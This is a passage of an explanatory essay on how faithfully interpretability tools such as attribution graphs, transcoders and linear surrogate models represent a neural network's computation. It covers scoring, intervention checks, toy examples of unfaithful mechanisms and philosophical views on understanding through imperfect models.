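Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error terms. The completeness score is then 0.8, regardless of path length. But if every path from the tokens to the output has two arrows, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with four arrows it falls to 0.41. A graph can therefore account for most of each step and still leave most of the computation from tokens to output unexplained.

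Ameisen and colleagues scored a graph for a prompt from a patent document, which the model completes with "telephone". The graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement was 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the difference, since separate transcoders generally need more steps.

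Pruning lowers completeness further. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams that most readers see, because those diagrams omit by design some necessary but dull parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic.

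In the worst cases, the error terms hide the part of the computation that matters most. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the Anthropic researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

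### Checking the graph against the original

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one set of paths computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the features for the rough size mostly intact, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

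In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graphs and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The differences grew with every layer after that, and errors in the size of the effects could become very large. The graphs therefore show a feature's effects on nearby layers more accurately than its effects many layers later.

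These checks are more lenient than they may seem. If the graph has a direct arrow from feature A to feature B, changing A will almost certainly change B as predicted, because the test uses the same constants as the graph. The effects further along the path are the informative ones. The researchers also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so the tests couldn't detect effects that work through attention. They usually changed several features at once, chose the layers where the change had the most effect, and often had to push features well below zero to alter the output. The results are reasonable evidence of an effect's direction but weak evidence of its size.

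Other researchers can now run similar tests on open models with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library whose developers tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### The same output by a different mechanism

A replacement can match every activation it was trained on and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. (Olah calls the work very preliminary.) The network uses two units for each input *x*:

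|*x*| = max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same units. Olah then made a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this input and produces the whole answer at once. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. But the original network does not treat that input specially, so the feature misrepresents the network.

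Suppose the extra feature adds max(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2, 0) to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active. On the repeated input, both the network and the transcoder output 1, 1, 1. If someone lowers *x*₁ to 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, 1, 1, while the transcoder outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The transcoder wrongly implies that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

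Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian as well, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly inaccurate. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match in real networks, because superposition probably adds irrelevant detail to the Jacobian.

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a two-layer network whose inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1. The network checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer computes

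*e* = max(*a* − *b* − 1, 0), *f* = max(*b* − *a* − 1, 0)

*g* = max(*c* − *d* − 1, 0), *h* = max(*d* − *c* − 1, 0)

and its second layer computes max(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1, 0), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The transcoder reproduced the activations perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first layer had become a lookup table that detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on it would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, but the network takes two.

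A simple lookup that gives the right answers adds up max(±(*a* − *b*) ± (*c* − *d*) − 3, 0) over the four choices of signs.

| Test | Network's answer | Lookup's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same input, with *e* set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An unfamiliar input: *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The training objective favors this shortcut. Once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds more.

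There is also evidence of this problem in real language models, though it is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. The study found that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders trained in a similar way showed no such imbalance. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with separate ones. The two kinds of Gemma transcoder came from different groups, so other differences may have contributed.

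One reader of the study objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two models could multiply by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication, and agree on every input. They would still respond differently if someone disabled an intermediate step, and that difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it.

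Pruning can mislead in a similar way. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that a pruning method can produce readable circuits that were not in the original model, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and performance.

### A close fit that misses the network's advantage

Even when a simplified model is close to the network on average, the small remainder may be what someone wants to understand. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model *g* to the network's predictions *f*. The fit is

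*R*² = 1 − E[(*f* − *g*)²] / Var(*f*)

where 1 means that the two always agree. The linear model scored 0.92, so it accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions.

Eshbaugh also compared each model's predictions with the actual costs. The network scored 0.87, a linear model trained on the costs scored 0.78, and the linear imitation of the network scored 0.67. The imitation lacked whatever made the network better than a linear model. It could show roughly which patients the network predicts will be expensive, but not why the network outperforms simpler methods.

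The imitation's low score of 0.67 doesn't by itself make it unfaithful, because the imitation is supposed to match the network rather than the costs. In theory, if both linear models are the best possible fits to the same data, the imitation can do worse than the ordinary model only by copying some of the network's errors, as a faithful explanation should.

Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices shows how a simplified model can diverge on new data from the network it imitates. The network learned from districts in the middle 80% of incomes, where a linear imitation matched its predictions with a fit of about 0.65. The fit fell to 0.29 in the poorest 10% of districts and stayed at about 0.65 in the richest 10%. In the richest districts, though, the imitation predicted prices better than the network did, while in the middle range it had been clearly worse. So one couldn't tell from the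 fit on familiar data where the imitation would stop matching the network, or from the steady fit in the richest districts that the network had become less accurate there.

### The same omission for two purposes

Treating attention as fixed can be harmless or can ruin an explanation, depending on the question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In their graph, the answer "B" traced back to the letter in that option and to a feature that activates just after it. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that recognition determined where the model attended, which the graph holds fixed. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

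A simplified version shows which inferences remain valid. Suppose one attention head gives 0.9 of its attention to option B, which has the right year, and 0.05 each to options A and C. The head then adds ten times each option's attention to the logit of that option's letter. The logits are 0.5 for A, 9 for B and 0.5 for C, and the graph has an arrow with a weight of 9 from option B to the answer.

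| Change to the prompt or network | Prediction with attention fixed | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the information about the letter in option B | B falls from 9 to 0 | B falls from 9 to 0 |
| Swap the years in options B and C | B stays at 9 | B falls to 0.5 and C rises to 9 |

The graph reliably shows where the letter in the answer came from, but it can't show whether the model can date the end of the war, because a model that always picked option B would produce the same graph.

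Whether the graph is unfaithful in the second case depends on its key. If the key rules out conclusions about changes that might redirect attention, the graph remains faithful but doesn't answer the teacher's question. If the key doesn't mention attention, the teacher may well conclude that swapping the years would make no difference.

Philosophers of science judge models in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accuracy isn't a model's only virtue, and cites Parker (2020) on the many considerations that bear on whether a model is adequate for its purpose. In this case, further interventions can repair the omission. Ameisen and colleagues used them to find three features that activate on correct options and are crucial to the answer, though how these features direct attention is still partly a guess.

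### Whether understanding requires truth

Some philosophers would say that a graph with known distortions can't explain anything, because explanations have to be true. If false explanations counted, Ptolemy's astronomy would explain the motion of the planets. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts this requirement for explanations in the traditional sense, but argues that opaque networks can't meet it. He thinks researchers should aim for understanding instead. On his view, false models can provide understanding, much as a subway map helps passengers by distorting distances.

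Páez draws on Catherine Elgin, who says that a model can be "true enough" if it is approximately true, differs from the truth in ways that don't matter, or fails only in cases nobody cares about. Other philosophers take a middle position, on which peripheral claims may be false but central claims must be true.

The strongest objection concerns understanding *why* something happened. Duncan Pritchard imagines a homeowner who believes vandals burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring. The homeowner clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer can't understand the collapse.

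Both examples are convincing, but their errors affect different things. Newtonian physics is wrong about a bridge by far less than any engineer needs to measure. The theory about vandals is wrong about the cause of the fire, so the owner might buy a better lock and leave the wiring alone. Which errors are acceptable therefore depends on the explanation's stated purpose. Someone who wants to prevent another fire can accept a mistake about when it started but needs to know the correct cause.

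Páez's claim that networks can't meet the stricter standard also looks too strong. He argues that their training involves randomness and that examining all their weights won't explain a particular decision. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so researchers can use interventions to establish some true causal claims about individual decisions, even if they can't give a complete account.

In practice, Páez wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed. He rejects explanations that only relate inputs to outputs, because such patterns may fail on new data. By that standard, a graph that skips a step in the computation may be true enough for someone who wants to know which words affected the answer, but not for someone checking whether the model carried out that step.
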